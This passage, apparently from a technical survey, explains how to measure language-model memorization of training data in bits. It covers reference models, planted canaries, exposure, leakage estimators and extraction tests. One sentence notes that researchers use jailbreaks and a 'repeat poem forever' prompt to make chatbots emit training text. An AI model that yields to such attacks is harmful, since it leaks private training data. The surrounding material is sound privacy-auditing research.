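If passages are independent, the bits measured for each one separately add up to no more than the total the weights hold about all of them. Suppose someone who has the weights sees the passages one at a time. The earlier passages alone give no information about the next one, but combined with the weights they can increase what the weights reveal about it and can't reduce it. For example, suppose two patients' files each contain a test result that is equally likely to be yes or no, and the weights reveal only whether the two results are the same. The weights then hold 1 bit about the pair, but measuring each result separately gives 0 bits.

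Duplicates can reverse the inequality. If the same 1,000-bit letter appears twice in the training data, a model that stores it once shortens the codelength of both copies, so the sum comes to 2,000 bits even though the model stores only 1,000. An evaluator should remove duplicates before summing.

### Memorized bits in FineWeb

Morris and colleagues applied their measure to FineWeb, a public collection of web text. They cut the text into 64-token passages and removed duplicates again, because 1% to 2% of the shortened passages would otherwise have been repeats. They then trained models of several sizes on different numbers of passages.

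When the reference model was the same size as the tested model, the number of memorized bits per passage rose with model size and fell as the dataset grew. This fits the capacity limits measured earlier with random tokens, since a larger dataset leaves less room for each passage.

They also used a larger reference model, called an oracle. Measured against the oracle, memorization rose with the size of the dataset and then fell. A model trained on few passages learned details of them that the oracle lacked. With more passages, the model began to learn general patterns, but it predicted the text worse than the oracle on average because it was smaller. *How much can language models memorize?*, a later version of the paper, describes the peak as the point where the model's capacity fills up.

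Part of the fall may come from the choice of reference. Suppose a passage takes 300 bits under a small model that was not trained on it, 250 bits under the same model after training on it, and 240 bits under the oracle. Training on the passage cut 50 bits, but the measure is zero because the oracle, which is better at predicting English in general, still takes fewer bits than the trained small model.

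Both reference models were also trained on the tested passages. Anything a reference model memorized about a passage lowers the tested model's count, which could also make the published figures too low.

The passages with the most memorized bits tended to contain rare words. In one model trained on about 260,000 passages, 17 of the top 20 included Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew text. Such text is unusual in a mostly English collection and has a long codelength under the reference, so memorizing it can save more bits. By contrast, the sentence about the kettle could score at most 46 bits, however well a model memorized it.

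### When average savings are a lower bound on mutual information

Codelengths give a guarantee when the secret's prior is known. Barber and Agakov published the argument in 2003, and Poole, Ozair and colleagues present it in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019). Let π(x) be the true prior probability of the secret x, p(x | w) the probability an ideal observer would assign to x after seeing the weights w, and q(x | w) the probability the model itself assigns to x.

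- The mutual information is the average of log₂ of p(x | w) / π(x).
- If the reference is the true prior, the average saving in codelength is the average of log₂ of q(x | w) / π(x).
- The first average minus the second is the average of log₂ of p(x | w) / q(x | w). This is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative, because no code can be shorter on average than one based on the correct probabilities.

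The average saving is therefore at most the mutual information, and equals it only if the model's probabilities match those of the ideal observer.

For example, the mutual information is 1.5 bits for the model that stores the cabinet code in one training run out of ten and otherwise makes one up, with no way to tell which has happened. Suppose this model always gives probability 1/4 to the code it has stored or made up and spreads the remaining 3/4 evenly over the other codes. When it has stored the true code, the saving is 17.9 bits. When it has made one up, the true code almost always takes 0.4 bits more than under the uniform prior. The average saving is 0.1 × 17.9 − 0.9 × 0.4, or about 1.4 bits, slightly less than the mutual information.

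These averages run over many training runs. An evaluator with only one model can instead average over many independent secrets in its training data.

#### Text with an unknown prior

Nobody knows the true prior for ordinary prose. A reference that differs from it uses more bits on average than the best possible code for such text, and the average saving can exceed the mutual information by up to that difference. To calculate the difference, the evaluator would need to know the entropy of the text.

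*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that any method that gives a reliable lower bound on entropy from samples alone, without assumptions about the distribution, needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the bound. With a billion samples, such a method could usually certify at most 60 to 70 bits, depending on the confidence required. At 1 bit per token, that is the entropy of two or three sentences. The same limit applies to mutual information, because a model cannot hold more information about a text than the text contains.

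Poole and colleagues note that an evaluator can still compare two models without knowing the entropy. If the evaluator scores both on the same passages, the entropy is the same for each and cancels out. The comparison shows which model encodes the passages in fewer bits, and by how many, but not how many bits either model has memorized.

### The cost of setting negative savings to zero

With the maximum in Morris and colleagues' formula, the average is no longer a lower bound on the mutual information, even when the reference is exactly right. In the cabinet example, the nine out of ten runs with a made-up code now contribute zero bits each instead of −0.4. This raises the average from 1.4 to 1.8 bits, above the mutual information of 1.5.

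A model can score above zero with no information about the secret. Suppose it spreads all of its probability evenly over a randomly chosen half of the million codes. If the true code is in that half, the model saves 1 bit. Otherwise the codelength is infinite, but the formula sets the saving to zero. The average saving is therefore 0.5 bits.

A model with no information about the codes can save at most (log₂ e)/e bits on average, or about 0.53, which it does by spreading its probability evenly over 37% of the codes. The earlier limit, that the chance of saving K or more bits by luck is at most 2^−K, gives a looser bound of 1.44 bits when integrated over all K ≥ 0.

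The error arises because a program that uses the better of two models also has to record which one it used. This record takes 1 bit per passage, which the formula leaves out. When the reference is the true prior, an evaluator can restore the guarantee by subtracting 1 bit from the average. An evaluator can also replace max(q(x), r(x)) with the average of q(x) and r(x). This average is a proper probability distribution, so the lower bound holds, and no passage can count for less than −1 bit. The sentence about the kettle would then have 21 memorized bits instead of 22.

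One bit hardly matters for a passage with a large saving, but it can make up most of the total when many small savings are added together. Across a million passages, the total could be as high as 530,000 bits even if the model had learned nothing about them.

Setting negative savings to zero for each token is worse, because the error can occur at every token. For a passage of 64 tokens, the error could average as much as 34 bits. In the worked example, this method gives 24 bits instead of 22. Zhang, Shang and Li use only the positive savings to find where in a text memorization is concentrated, but keep the negative ones when they compare whole passages. Song and Ye also keep the negative terms in their count.

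### Choosing the reference

A weak reference makes general learning look like memorization. Suppose the evaluator replaces the reference in the worked example with one trained on thousands of household notes. The new reference might give "blue" a probability of 1/32 and "kettle" a probability of 1/256, because people often hide keys in kitchens. The saving on these two words then falls from 18 bits to 11, although the tested model has not changed.

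A reference model that has seen the passage causes the opposite error. If it had memorized the note as well as the tested model had, the saving would be about zero, and the evaluator might miss the memorization.

Zhang, Shang and Li measured this second error by increasing the reference's exposure to the test sequences. They used AUC to score how well the savings separated those sequences from controls. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. As exposure increased, the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.49.

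A separate experiment compared four references. Three had not seen the test sequences: a matched model, a model trained from a different random start, and a model trained on different data. Each gave an AUC of 1.00. The fourth, a copy of the tested model with added noise, gave only 0.58. An evaluator therefore cannot create a reference by slightly damaging the tested model in the hope that it loses the memorized text first.

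These scores show that the savings can rank sequences correctly, but not that the bit counts are right, because adding 50 bits to every saving would leave the AUC unchanged.

Matched controls can provide an estimate of the error. These are texts similar to the test passages but known to be absent from both models' training data. The average saving on them should be close to zero. If it is 9 bits, the tested model is better than the reference at predicting this kind of text. An average saving of 12 bits on the training passages would then include only about 3 bits that depend on having trained on them. This correction works for an average over many passages, but the tested model's advantage on any one passage could be much larger or smaller than 9 bits.

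It would take less work to skip the reference and measure only how compressible the passage is. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization* by having the model OLMo-1B continue 240,000 training passages. They compared two measures of each passage's compressibility with the number of edits needed to turn the model's continuation into the real one. The correlation was only about 0.6. When they pooled all the passages that needed the same number of edits, an entropy measure reached a correlation of 0.97. The pooled result describes a regularity in the training data, but it can't be used to measure how much a model holds about a particular patient's letter.

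### Retraining without the passage

The most direct reference is a model trained the same way on the same data without the passage. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) defines a document's counterfactual memorization as the average performance on it of models trained with the document, minus that of models trained without it.

For each of three datasets, they took about 2.1 million documents and trained 400 models with 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the documents. Any given document was in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of the rest, so they could use the same 400 models for every document instead of retraining for each one.

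The highest scores went to unusual texts, such as a press release in capital letters, a recipe and a page partly in Arabic. News reports of specific events came next. Documents based on a template scored low. Two nearly identical reports on stock options scored below 0.04, compared with 0.65 for the press release. Very difficult documents also scored low, because even the models trained on them did not learn them.

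These scores are differences in accuracy, the share of tokens for which the model's top choice is correct. Accuracy can miss retention that matters. Suppose training on a record raises the probability of a six-digit code from one in a million to one in ten, but another code remains more likely. Accuracy may not change, while the codelength falls by 16.6 bits. Tiwari and colleagues used log-probabilities in their smaller retraining experiment, so that result is a difference in codelength.

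Counterfactual memorization is also an average over many training runs. Someone evaluating one released model would compare the passage's codelength under that model with its codelength under models trained without the passage. Averaging the probabilities of several such models gives a single reference distribution that depends less on randomness in any one run.

Near-duplicates score low, which helps filter out boilerplate but can hide a secret. If the cabinet code appears in seven records, removing one of them barely changes the model's predictions, so each record scores close to zero even if the model can recite the code. The evaluator has to retrain the model with all seven removed. For a model with billions of parameters, even one such training run is usually too expensive for anyone but the developer.

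### Estimates from a single model

Tiwari and colleagues designed their prior-aware metric to avoid that work. It divides an ending's probability after its own opening by its average probability after other openings (5,000 of them in the large experiments). The base-2 logarithm of this ratio is in bits, but it measures how strongly the model connects the ending to the opening, whether or not the connection comes from memorization.

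The highest-scoring example shown has a ratio of 4,052, or 12 bits. Its ending is "South Atlantic Sea Zone", and its opening already contains "Sea Zone", so the model may have copied part of the ending from the prompt. The problem is even clearer with arithmetic. The digits of 2¹⁰⁰ are very unlikely after a random opening and very likely after a request for 2¹⁰⁰, so a model that can do the calculation would get a very high score without having memorized anything.

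The metric can also be too low, as it would be for a memorized slogan that the model is likely to produce after almost any opening. Tiwari and colleagues found that scores level off for the most memorized passages. They recommend using the metric to rank passages, not as a calibrated substitute for retraining. They also warn that it may be biased for chatbots, because random openings from web text don't resemble the text developers train them on last.

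Another approach is to compare the average codelengths of training passages and held-out passages under the same model. This requires no second model, so a weak reference cannot inflate the difference. But the two groups must be equally hard to predict, and the difference is a poor estimate of how much the model memorized from a single passage, because some passages are much easier to predict than others.

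Besides memorization, the gap can also grow because a model gets worse at predicting new text. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues trained models for 60 passes over documents from C4, a collection of web pages. The models predicted 44% of tokens correctly in their training documents and 28% in held-out ones. Accuracy on held-out text had started to fall after about five passes, so part of the final gap reflects that decline.

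Researchers can tell the two causes apart by using an artificial language. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, an untrained model needs 35.4 bits for each string, and a model that has fully learned the grammar needs 20.9. If a model needs 25 bits for held-out strings and 18 for training strings, the gap is 7 bits, but the grammar can't explain 2.9 of them. The other 4.1 bits measure how far the model is from fully learning the grammar.

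## Planting secrets to estimate leakage

Every count of memorized bits in ordinary text depends on an uncertain reference codelength. An evaluator who can add records to the training data can avoid this problem by planting randomly generated secrets. The reference codelength of a uniformly random six-digit code is log₂(10⁶), or about 19.9 bits, and a model can't shorten it by being good at predicting English or clinic records.

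Researchers call a planted secret a canary, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas. The procedure works as follows:

- Draw secrets at random from a fixed set, such as all six-digit codes. Keep some of them out of the training data.
- Decide how often each planted secret will appear, and in what surrounding text.
- Train the model in the same way as the version intended for release.
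- Give the model the text that precedes each secret, and record the probability it assigns to the secret. The number of memorized bits is log₂ of the number of possible secrets, minus the codelength.
- Score the unused secrets in the same way, as a check.

Suppose the trained model gives the cabinet code a probability of 0.02. Its codelength is then 5.6 bits, so the model has stored 14.3 of the 19.9 bits.

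The unused secrets should show no savings on average. If they show savings, the random number generator may be faulty, or some of the unused secrets may have entered the training data. In the random-token experiments by Tan and colleagues, the average across 1,024 unused sequences never exceeded 0.25 memorized bits out of 704.

A planted secret can be as small as one bit. Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026), in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, added a random label, A or B, to each patient's hospital record. A model can often predict the next event in a patient's treatment from general medical patterns, but it can't use them to predict the label. The researchers deliberately overtrained a small model on 1,000 patients. The model gave the correct label an average probability of 98% for those patients and 50% for 28,560 patients who were not in the training data.

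The model was often very confident about the unused labels too, but it was wrong half the time. An evaluator who set negative savings to zero would therefore count an average of up to half a bit of leakage for each patient who was not in the training data.

### Exposure

The best-known score for planted secrets uses ranks instead of probabilities. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, sort all possible secrets by the probability the model gives them and define:

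exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

For a six-digit code, exposure is 19.9 bits at rank 1 and 0 at rank one million. Guessing the code in random order takes about 500,000 attempts on average, while guessing in the model's order takes as many attempts as the code's rank. Exposure is log₂ of the ratio of the first number to the second, plus 1 bit that Carlini and colleagues add to simplify the formula.

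A secret the model has never seen is equally likely to have any rank, so its exposure has a median of 1 bit and a mean of 1.4 bits. It reaches 10 bits about once in 1,000 cases.

Rank and probability can disagree, as in these three invented models:

| Probability of the true code | Codes with a higher probability | Memorized bits | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 3.3 | 19.9 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 14.3 | 19.9 |
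| 0.02 | 9 | 14.3 | 16.6 |

A thief who can read the first model's token probabilities can score all million codes and will try the right one first, but a thief who can only sample text will see it about once in 100,000 samples. With the third model, the thief who can read probabilities needs ten tries at the cabinet, and the one who can only sample text will see the code once in 50 samples. Exposure is therefore a better guide to what an observer can do with the probabilities, while memorized bits better indicate how often the secret appears in generated text.

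If an evaluator ranks every possible secret, exposure is at least the number of memorized bits. For example, a secret ranked 10th has a probability of at most 1/10, because nine others are at least as likely and all the probabilities add up to 1.

Carlini and colleagues planted the phrase "The random number is 281265017" in a collection of financial news. Of the billion possible numbers, the trained model gave this one the highest probability, so its exposure was 29.9 bits, the maximum. The whole phrase had a codelength of 14.6 bits, so the model had stored at least 15.3 bits of the number. Greedy decoding would still have missed the number, because the model gave 0 the highest probability as the first digit.

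They also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. When they inserted a phrase of random words 10,000 times among about a billion training sequences, its exposure reached 10 bits. This means the phrase ranked above all but one in 1,000 alternatives. They describe it as 1,000 times more likely than a random alternative, but exposure measures only rank.

Ranking a secret against every alternative is often impossible, so Carlini and colleagues score a sample of alternatives, fit a curve to their codelengths, and extrapolate. On a million samples, a statistical test detected no difference between the curve and the data. But a million samples contain almost no information about ranks beyond one in a million, which corresponds to 20 bits of exposure. One of their experiments used secrets of 144 bits. Measuring memorized bits doesn't require extrapolation, because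 the evaluator needs only the probability of the planted secret.

### Bits stored by supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Tan and colleagues used planted secrets to compare two ways of training the same LoRA adapter. The adapter had 2.2 million parameters and modified Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small chat model. The main task was to read an ID number from a personnel record in the prompt. The researchers planted questions such as "What is the code of user80400?" among the 2,000 training prompts. The answers to these questions did not appear in the prompt, so the model could answer them only from memory.

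They trained the adapter for three passes over the data, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with GRPO. GRPO generated eight answers to each prompt and rewarded those that matched the target. The table gives averages over secrets and three repetitions of the experiment:

| Secret | Appearances in the training data | Bits stored by supervised fine-tuning | Bits stored by GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
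| Two-digit code (6.6 bits) | 4 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Two-digit code (6.6 bits) | 16 or 64 | almost all | 0 |
| Eight-digit identifier (26.4 bits) | 1 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Eight-digit identifier (26.4 bits) | 4 | 18.9 | 0 |
| Eight-digit identifier (26.4 bits) | 16 | 23.8 | 0 |

An identifier that appeared once had an average codelength of about 21.9 bits, which corresponds to a probability of one in 4 million. After four appearances, the probability was about one in 180, and after sixteen it was one in six. An attacker who samples text would probably never see an identifier that appeared once, but would soon see one that appeared sixteen times. These are averages, so some identifiers may have been much easier to obtain.

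GRPO reached the same 100% accuracy on the main task. It never produced a correct eight-digit identifier, so it never received a reward for one. For each two-digit code that appeared 64 times, at most 10 of the 1,536 generated answers were correct.

GRPO may have learned a little about the secrets despite the zeros in the table. Before training, the two-digit codes had an average codelength of 9.1 bits, more than the 6.6 bits of a blind guess, because the model also gave some probability to answers that were not two-digit codes. GRPO reduced this to 8.9 bits, but the formula gives zero until the codelength drops below 6.6. The reduction was 0.10 bits for codes that GRPO never guessed and 0.48 bits for the one it guessed most often, which suggests that it had begun to learn that code.

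### The text around the secret

The prompts in this experiment did not contain the planted answers, and that choice has a large effect. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B to classify questions from bank customers. They added 64 records with invented customers, each with a random four-digit code that the model had to include in its answer. In one version of the experiment, the customer's question also contained the code, and in the other, the word "redacted" replaced it.

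The researchers then hid the code in both versions and measured its exposure, which could be at most 13.3 bits. After training on visible codes, the median exposure stayed below 1.2 bits even when a code had appeared 64 times, close to the value for an unseen secret. After training on redacted codes, the median exposure reached the maximum by 16 appearances. When the researchers put a different code in the question, the model trained on visible codes copied the new one every time.

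This is probably because a model that can copy a code from the prompt already gives it a probability near 1. The code then adds almost nothing to the log-loss, so training does little to make the model store it. Schwarzschild and colleagues also disguised the codes, for example as binary numbers or a sequence of fruit names. The exposure of disguised codes was usually between that of visible and redacted codes.

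An evaluator should therefore plant secrets where the model can copy them from its input only if it can also copy the real ones. If a clinic fine-tunes a model to summarize letters, and the summaries repeat codes from the letters, the planted codes should be visible in the letters too. Redacted codes are the right test when the model has to answer questions without seeing the letter. When training covers every token of a document, the model usually can't copy the first mention of a code from earlier text, even if it can copy later mentions.

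Exposure also depended on when the codes appeared in training and on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. With a constant learning rate, redacted codes that appeared eight times had a median exposure of 3.7 bits if all the appearances came in the first fifth of training and 13.3 bits if they came in the last fifth. When the learning rate declined during training, the order reversed, with 8.8 bits for early appearances and 1.3 bits for late ones.

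Planted secrets can affect each other's exposure. Codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 bits when all the planted codes appeared four times, but 13.3 bits when some of the others appeared more often. This is a problem for evaluators who want to plant many secrets to get a precise estimate. In a single run with Qwen3-4B, adding 64 codes that each appeared eight times raised the median exposure of the original codes from 1.9 to 7.2 bits, while adding 512 codes that each appeared once did not raise it. Planting many rare secrets may therefore distort the measurement less than repeating a few.

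### Estimating min-entropy leakage

Min-entropy leakage depends on how often the best guess is right over many training runs, so one secret in one model is not enough to estimate it. Planting many similar secrets in one model is a substitute for training many models that takes less compute.

Suppose an evaluator plants 1,000 six-digit codes, and the model's top-ranked code is correct for 100 of them. The estimated chance of a correct guess is 10%, compared with one in a million without the model, which gives a leakage of 16.6 bits. If the 1,000 outcomes are independent, the 95% confidence interval is 16.3 to 16.9 bits. However, the same random variation in a single training run affects all the codes, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

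If none of the guesses is correct, the chance of success could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean a leakage of about 11.5 bits. Showing that the leakage is at most 1 bit would take about 1.5 million planted codes and no correct guesses. The result also applies only to this way of guessing. An observer might do better, for example by correcting for codes such as 123456 that the model rated as more probable even before it was trained on the planted records.

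#### Frequency counts and nearest neighbors

Researchers in quantitative information flow have developed methods that use only examples to look for the best way to guess a secret from a system's output. The simplest method uses counts to fill in the channel table, which gives the probability of each output for each secret. The evaluator runs the system many times on known secrets and records the outputs. For each output, the best guess is the secret that produced it most often.

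Counts are useless for an output that has never occurred. With 10,000 equally likely outputs and 10,000 examples, about 37% of the outputs don't appear in any example. The problem is worse if an evaluator treats the weights as the output, because separate training runs almost never produce identical weights.

Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019), in *F-BLEAU*, use nearest neighbors instead. For a new output, the method finds the most similar output among the examples and guesses the secret behind it. A second version takes a vote among several neighbors, and the number of neighbors grows slowly with the number of examples. Both versions converge to the best possible error rate if the number of outputs is finite, and the second can also handle continuous outputs. The table shows how many examples the methods needed in three artificial systems:

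| System | Error rate of the best guess | Counts | Nearest neighbor | Several neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 secrets, 10,000 outputs, little noise | 0.7% | 35,016 | 333 | 458 |
| 100 secrets, 10,000 outputs, more noise | 36.4% | 152,904 | 152,698 | 68,058 |
| 100 secrets, 100 outputs, random channel table | 97.9% | 10,070 | 10,070 | 10,070 |

Nearest-neighbor methods help when similar outputs tend to come from the same secret. When the researchers designed a system in which adjacent outputs came from different secrets, counting needed fewer examples than either nearest-neighbor version. No method is fastest for every system, and none is guaranteed to be accurate after a fixed number of examples. Their tool, F-BLEAU, therefore runs several methods and picks the one that converges fastest.

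These sample sizes are for estimating the error rate, which can be a misleading target for leakage. For the random table, they give an estimated error rate within 0.5 percentage points of the true value, 97.9%. The estimated chance of a right guess could then be anywhere from 1.6% to 2.6%, and the estimated leakage from 0.7 to 1.4 bits. An evaluator who cares about min-entropy leakage should set the tolerance on the chance of a right guess instead.

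All of these methods also need at least one example of every secret. For the cabinet code, that means a million examples.

#### Learned estimators of g-leakage

An evaluator can reduce this number by asking an easier question. Romanelli, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning*, train a classifier to predict the observer's best action instead of the secret itself. The method works as follows:

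- Collect pairs of a secret x and the output y that it produced.
- For every action w open to the observer, add g(w, x) copies of the pair (w, y) to a new training set. If an action is worth 5 for this secret and another is worth 1, the first gets five copies and the second gets one. Fractional gains need scaling first.
- Train a classifier, such as a neural network, to predict w from y.
- Let the classifier choose actions for new examples, and average the gains.

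In one test, the secret was a 128-bit password, and the observer wanted only its seventh bit. There are far too many passwords to sample, but the bit has only two possible values, and 10,000 to 50,000 training examples were enough to estimate the leakage with a small error. Another test had 10 secrets and 16,000 outputs, and the observer was allowed two guesses. Learned estimators were much more accurate there than counting with the same number of examples. The researchers used another 50,000 examples to measure the gains.

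For a language model, an evaluator could give the classifier the token probabilities and have it predict only the first digit of each planted code. With ten possible answers, a few thousand secrets might be enough. The classifier can't do better than the best possible guesser, so its average gain on new examples is, apart from sampling error, a lower limit on the gain an observer could achieve.

Learned estimators can miss rare disclosures. Romanelli and colleagues describe a password checker that prints only "success" or "fail". A random sample would almost certainly contain no successes, so the leakage estimate would be close to zero even if a success were extremely valuable to the observer. Similarly, an estimate based on 1,000 training runs would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs and exposes everything.

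### How many bits a sample can certify

As with ordinary text, samples can certify only a small lower bound on mutual information unless we make assumptions about the distribution. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* gives a limit of 2 ln N + 5 nats for N samples at 99% confidence, or about 27 bits for 1,000 samples.

A small sample cannot distinguish a huge set of possible values from a large one. Suppose 1,000 samples contain no repeats. A thousand draws from 100 million equally likely values would usually contain no repeats either, and that distribution has only 26.6 bits of entropy. A method that has to be right in both cases can't report much more than 26.6 bits.

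The evaluator already knows the entropy of planted secrets, and the model serves as an explicit decoder because it assigns a probability to every possible secret. Only the average codelength has to be estimated, which is as easy as estimating any other average if no single codelength can be extremely large. The evaluator can ensure this by averaging the model's probabilities with the uniform prior, which adds at most 1 bit to each secret's codelength.

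For 1,000 six-digit codes, the average codelength is then accurate to within 0.9 bits, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 random 704-bit sequences, it is accurate to within about 30 bits. If the measured average for these sequences is 100 bits, the evaluator can certify more than 570 bits of mutual information per sequence, about 20 times the general limit.

This calculation assumes independent samples, but secrets planted in the same model may influence each other. The earlier limit on savings by luck does not require independence. It also applies to the total saving across all the secrets planted in one model, provided the evaluator includes negative savings.

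For data with an unknown prior, *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* proposes estimating two entropies with trained models and subtracting the second from the first. In a test where the true value was 106 units, this method gave 104, while the best method based on lower bounds gave 62. The result may be too high or too low, because either entropy may be overestimated. If the prior is known, the first entropy has no error, so the result is a lower bound.

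### From random strings to natural text

Planted secrets show how strongly a training method tends to make a model store a certain kind of record, but not how many bits the model holds about a particular patient's letter. Only someone who controls the training data can plant them, so an outside evaluator cannot use them on a model that a company has already released.

Leakage estimates based on random strings could be too high or too low for real private text. Random strings are unusual, which may make them stand out in training. Carlini and colleagues recommend secrets very unlike the rest of the data for worst-case estimates and more typical ones for average cases. But random strings contain more bits than ordinary text of the same length, so storing them may take more repetitions. A natural secret may also appear in several wordings that reinforce one another.

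Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, compared several kinds of planted text while fine-tuning Google's Gemma 3 12B on corporate emails. They planted 3,000 examples of each kind and left 3,000 out of training. The kinds included random tokens, real emails, and emails a model had written at a high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common. With LoRA adapters, the high-temperature emails produced stronger evidence of memorization than the other kinds.

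A small adapter may be unable to learn text that is too random. The level of randomness that led to the most memorization rose with adapter size. It was also lower when the attacker had to reconstruct missing text than when they only had to recognize a planted example. A test with random tokens alone could therefore underestimate how much an adapter stores about real emails.

High-temperature text is also useful for counting bits because the evaluator can record the probability of every token as the model generates it. The prior is therefore known, even though the text resembles real emails. This gives an exact reference codelength unless the evaluator later discards some of the generated emails, which would change the prior.

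Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that their results do not show how large the risk is for natural private records. They suggest that random codes may be reasonable stand-ins for identity numbers, but that models may memorize facts about a person's life quite differently. Stibbe and colleagues are similarly cautious about their patient labels. Their overtrained model recalled the labels and could also reproduce long stretches of the patients' records. They have not yet tested whether a model with normal training is more likely to reproduce a patient's record if it recalls that patient's label. Until someone tests this, an evaluator has to try to extract a real record to find out whether a model will reproduce it.

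## What extraction attacks show, and how to read them in bits

Evaluators usually attempt extraction by giving the model the opening of a passage from its training data and comparing its continuation with the original. Researchers call this discoverable extraction. In a common version, the opening and the continuation are each 50 tokens long, the model uses greedy decoding, and only an exact match counts.

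A greedy match is a yes-or-no result that can mislead in both directions. Suppose each token in a 50-token ending is the most likely one at its position, with a probability of 0.5. Greedy decoding reproduces the ending every time, although its codelength is 50 bits and random sampling would produce it about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Now suppose that 49 of the tokens are almost certain and one is only the second most likely at its position, with a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding never reproduces this ending, but random sampling does in about two attempts out of five.

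Probabilistic extraction avoids this problem. The evaluator feeds the real ending to the model and computes the probability that one sampled continuation would match it exactly. This takes a single pass through the model, even for an ending that would take a billion samples to appear.

This measurement requires token probabilities, which the companies behind commercial chatbots often do not provide. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) points out that chatbots also tend not to complete a passage from their training data when given only its opening. To get chatbots to produce training text, researchers use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training, or fine-tune the model through the company's service. In one well-known attack, researchers told a chatbot to repeat the word "poem" forever.

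### From a probability to a number of attempts

If a single attempt produces the text with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, and each extra bit of codelength doubles that number. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, restate a definition by Hayes and others that also fixes the desired chance of success, c. The number of independent attempts is then:

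n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

For a 95% chance and a small p, this is about 3/p:

| Probability per attempt | Codelength | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 bits | 3,000 |
| 3 in 100,000 | 15 bits | 100,000 |
| 10⁻²¹ | 70 bits | 3 × 10²¹ |
| 10⁻²⁷ | 90 bits | 3 × 10²⁷ |

These figures depend on the decoding method. Many studies use top-40 sampling, in which the model chooses only among its 40 most probable tokens at each step. This makes likely texts somewhat more likely and gives zero probability to any text that contains a token outside the top 40. An evaluator comparing two codelengths has to use the same decoding method for both.

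A text's codelength under the tested model measures how hard the text is to obtain by sampling, but the number of memorized bits also depends on a reference model. If a paragraph from a novel takes 60 bits under the tested model and 140 under the reference, the tested model has memorized 80 bits of it, even though no attacker could realistically obtain the paragraph by sampling.

### Matched controls and the conformal test

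An evaluator without a suitable reference model can use matched controls, which are texts of the same kind that were not in the training data. Cooper and colleagues show why controls matter with a deliberately flawed attack, in which they asked the chat model OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat passages word for word. It succeeded with 70.1% of 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 newer passages, so the first figure is not evidence of extraction.

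They turn this comparison into a statistical test, called a conformal test. The evaluator chooses the model, the prompts, the decoding method and an acceptable rate of false positives, then scores N controls and the passage in question. The score is usually the probability of the ending. The result is a p-value:

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the passage) / (N + 1)

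The evaluator claims memorization if the p-value is at most the chosen rate. With 5,000 controls and a rate of 0.1%, the passage must score higher than the fifth-best control. If the passage was not in the training data and the evaluator picked it in the same way as the controls, it is equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the ranking. Its chance of landing in the top five is therefore 5 in 5,001, however the scores are distributed.

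The guarantee covers one passage at a time, so an evaluator who tests 5,000 passages the model has never seen should expect about five false claims. Keeping the chance of even one false claim across all 5,000 below 0.1% would take about five million controls. The 0.1% rate for a single passage is an average over the sets of controls the evaluator might have drawn, and for 95% of those sets the true rate lies between 0.03% and 0.2%.

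#### Wikipedia passages in OLMo 2

Cooper and colleagues applied the method to the base version of OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between 2021 and the end of 2023, when the training data ends, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and continued by greedy decoding:

| Length of the ending | Training passages reproduced | Floor from the controls | Floor as a share of the reproduced passages |
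|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

A study without controls would have reported that the model had memorized 7.54% of the short endings. We would expect about a quarter of that rate on text the model had never seen. Comparing the two rates doesn't identify which of the reproduced passages the model had memorized.

An evaluator who uses probabilities instead of greedy matches can set the same false-positive rate for 10-token and 50-token endings. At a rate of 0.1%, a 10-token ending counts as memorized if its probability is above 0.95 (a codelength below 0.07 bits), while the threshold for a 50-token ending is only 0.0000089 (16.8 bits). After subtracting the false positives, Cooper and colleagues estimate that at least 1.06% of the short endings and 2.64% of the long ones were memorized. The long endings therefore provide more evidence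 of memorization, although greedy decoding reproduced only a tenth as many long endings as short ones.

The estimate depends on the quality of the controls. Twelve of the 5,000 controls contained older text that had been in the training data. Such controls score high and raise the threshold. Removing them increased the estimate for long endings at the strictest possible setting from 0.44% to 3.06%. The opposite error is harder to detect. If entries from 2024 are less predictable than older ones because they contain more new names and events, the threshold will be too low and the estimate will be too high.

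### Memorized text that nobody could sample

A single book has no population of passages to sample from, so Cooper and colleagues compared four books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with newer books by the same authors. They moved a 100-token window through each book, using the first 50 tokens as the prompt and computing the top-40 probability of the other 50. They rounded the highest probability in the newer book up to a power of ten and used that as the threshold for the older one.

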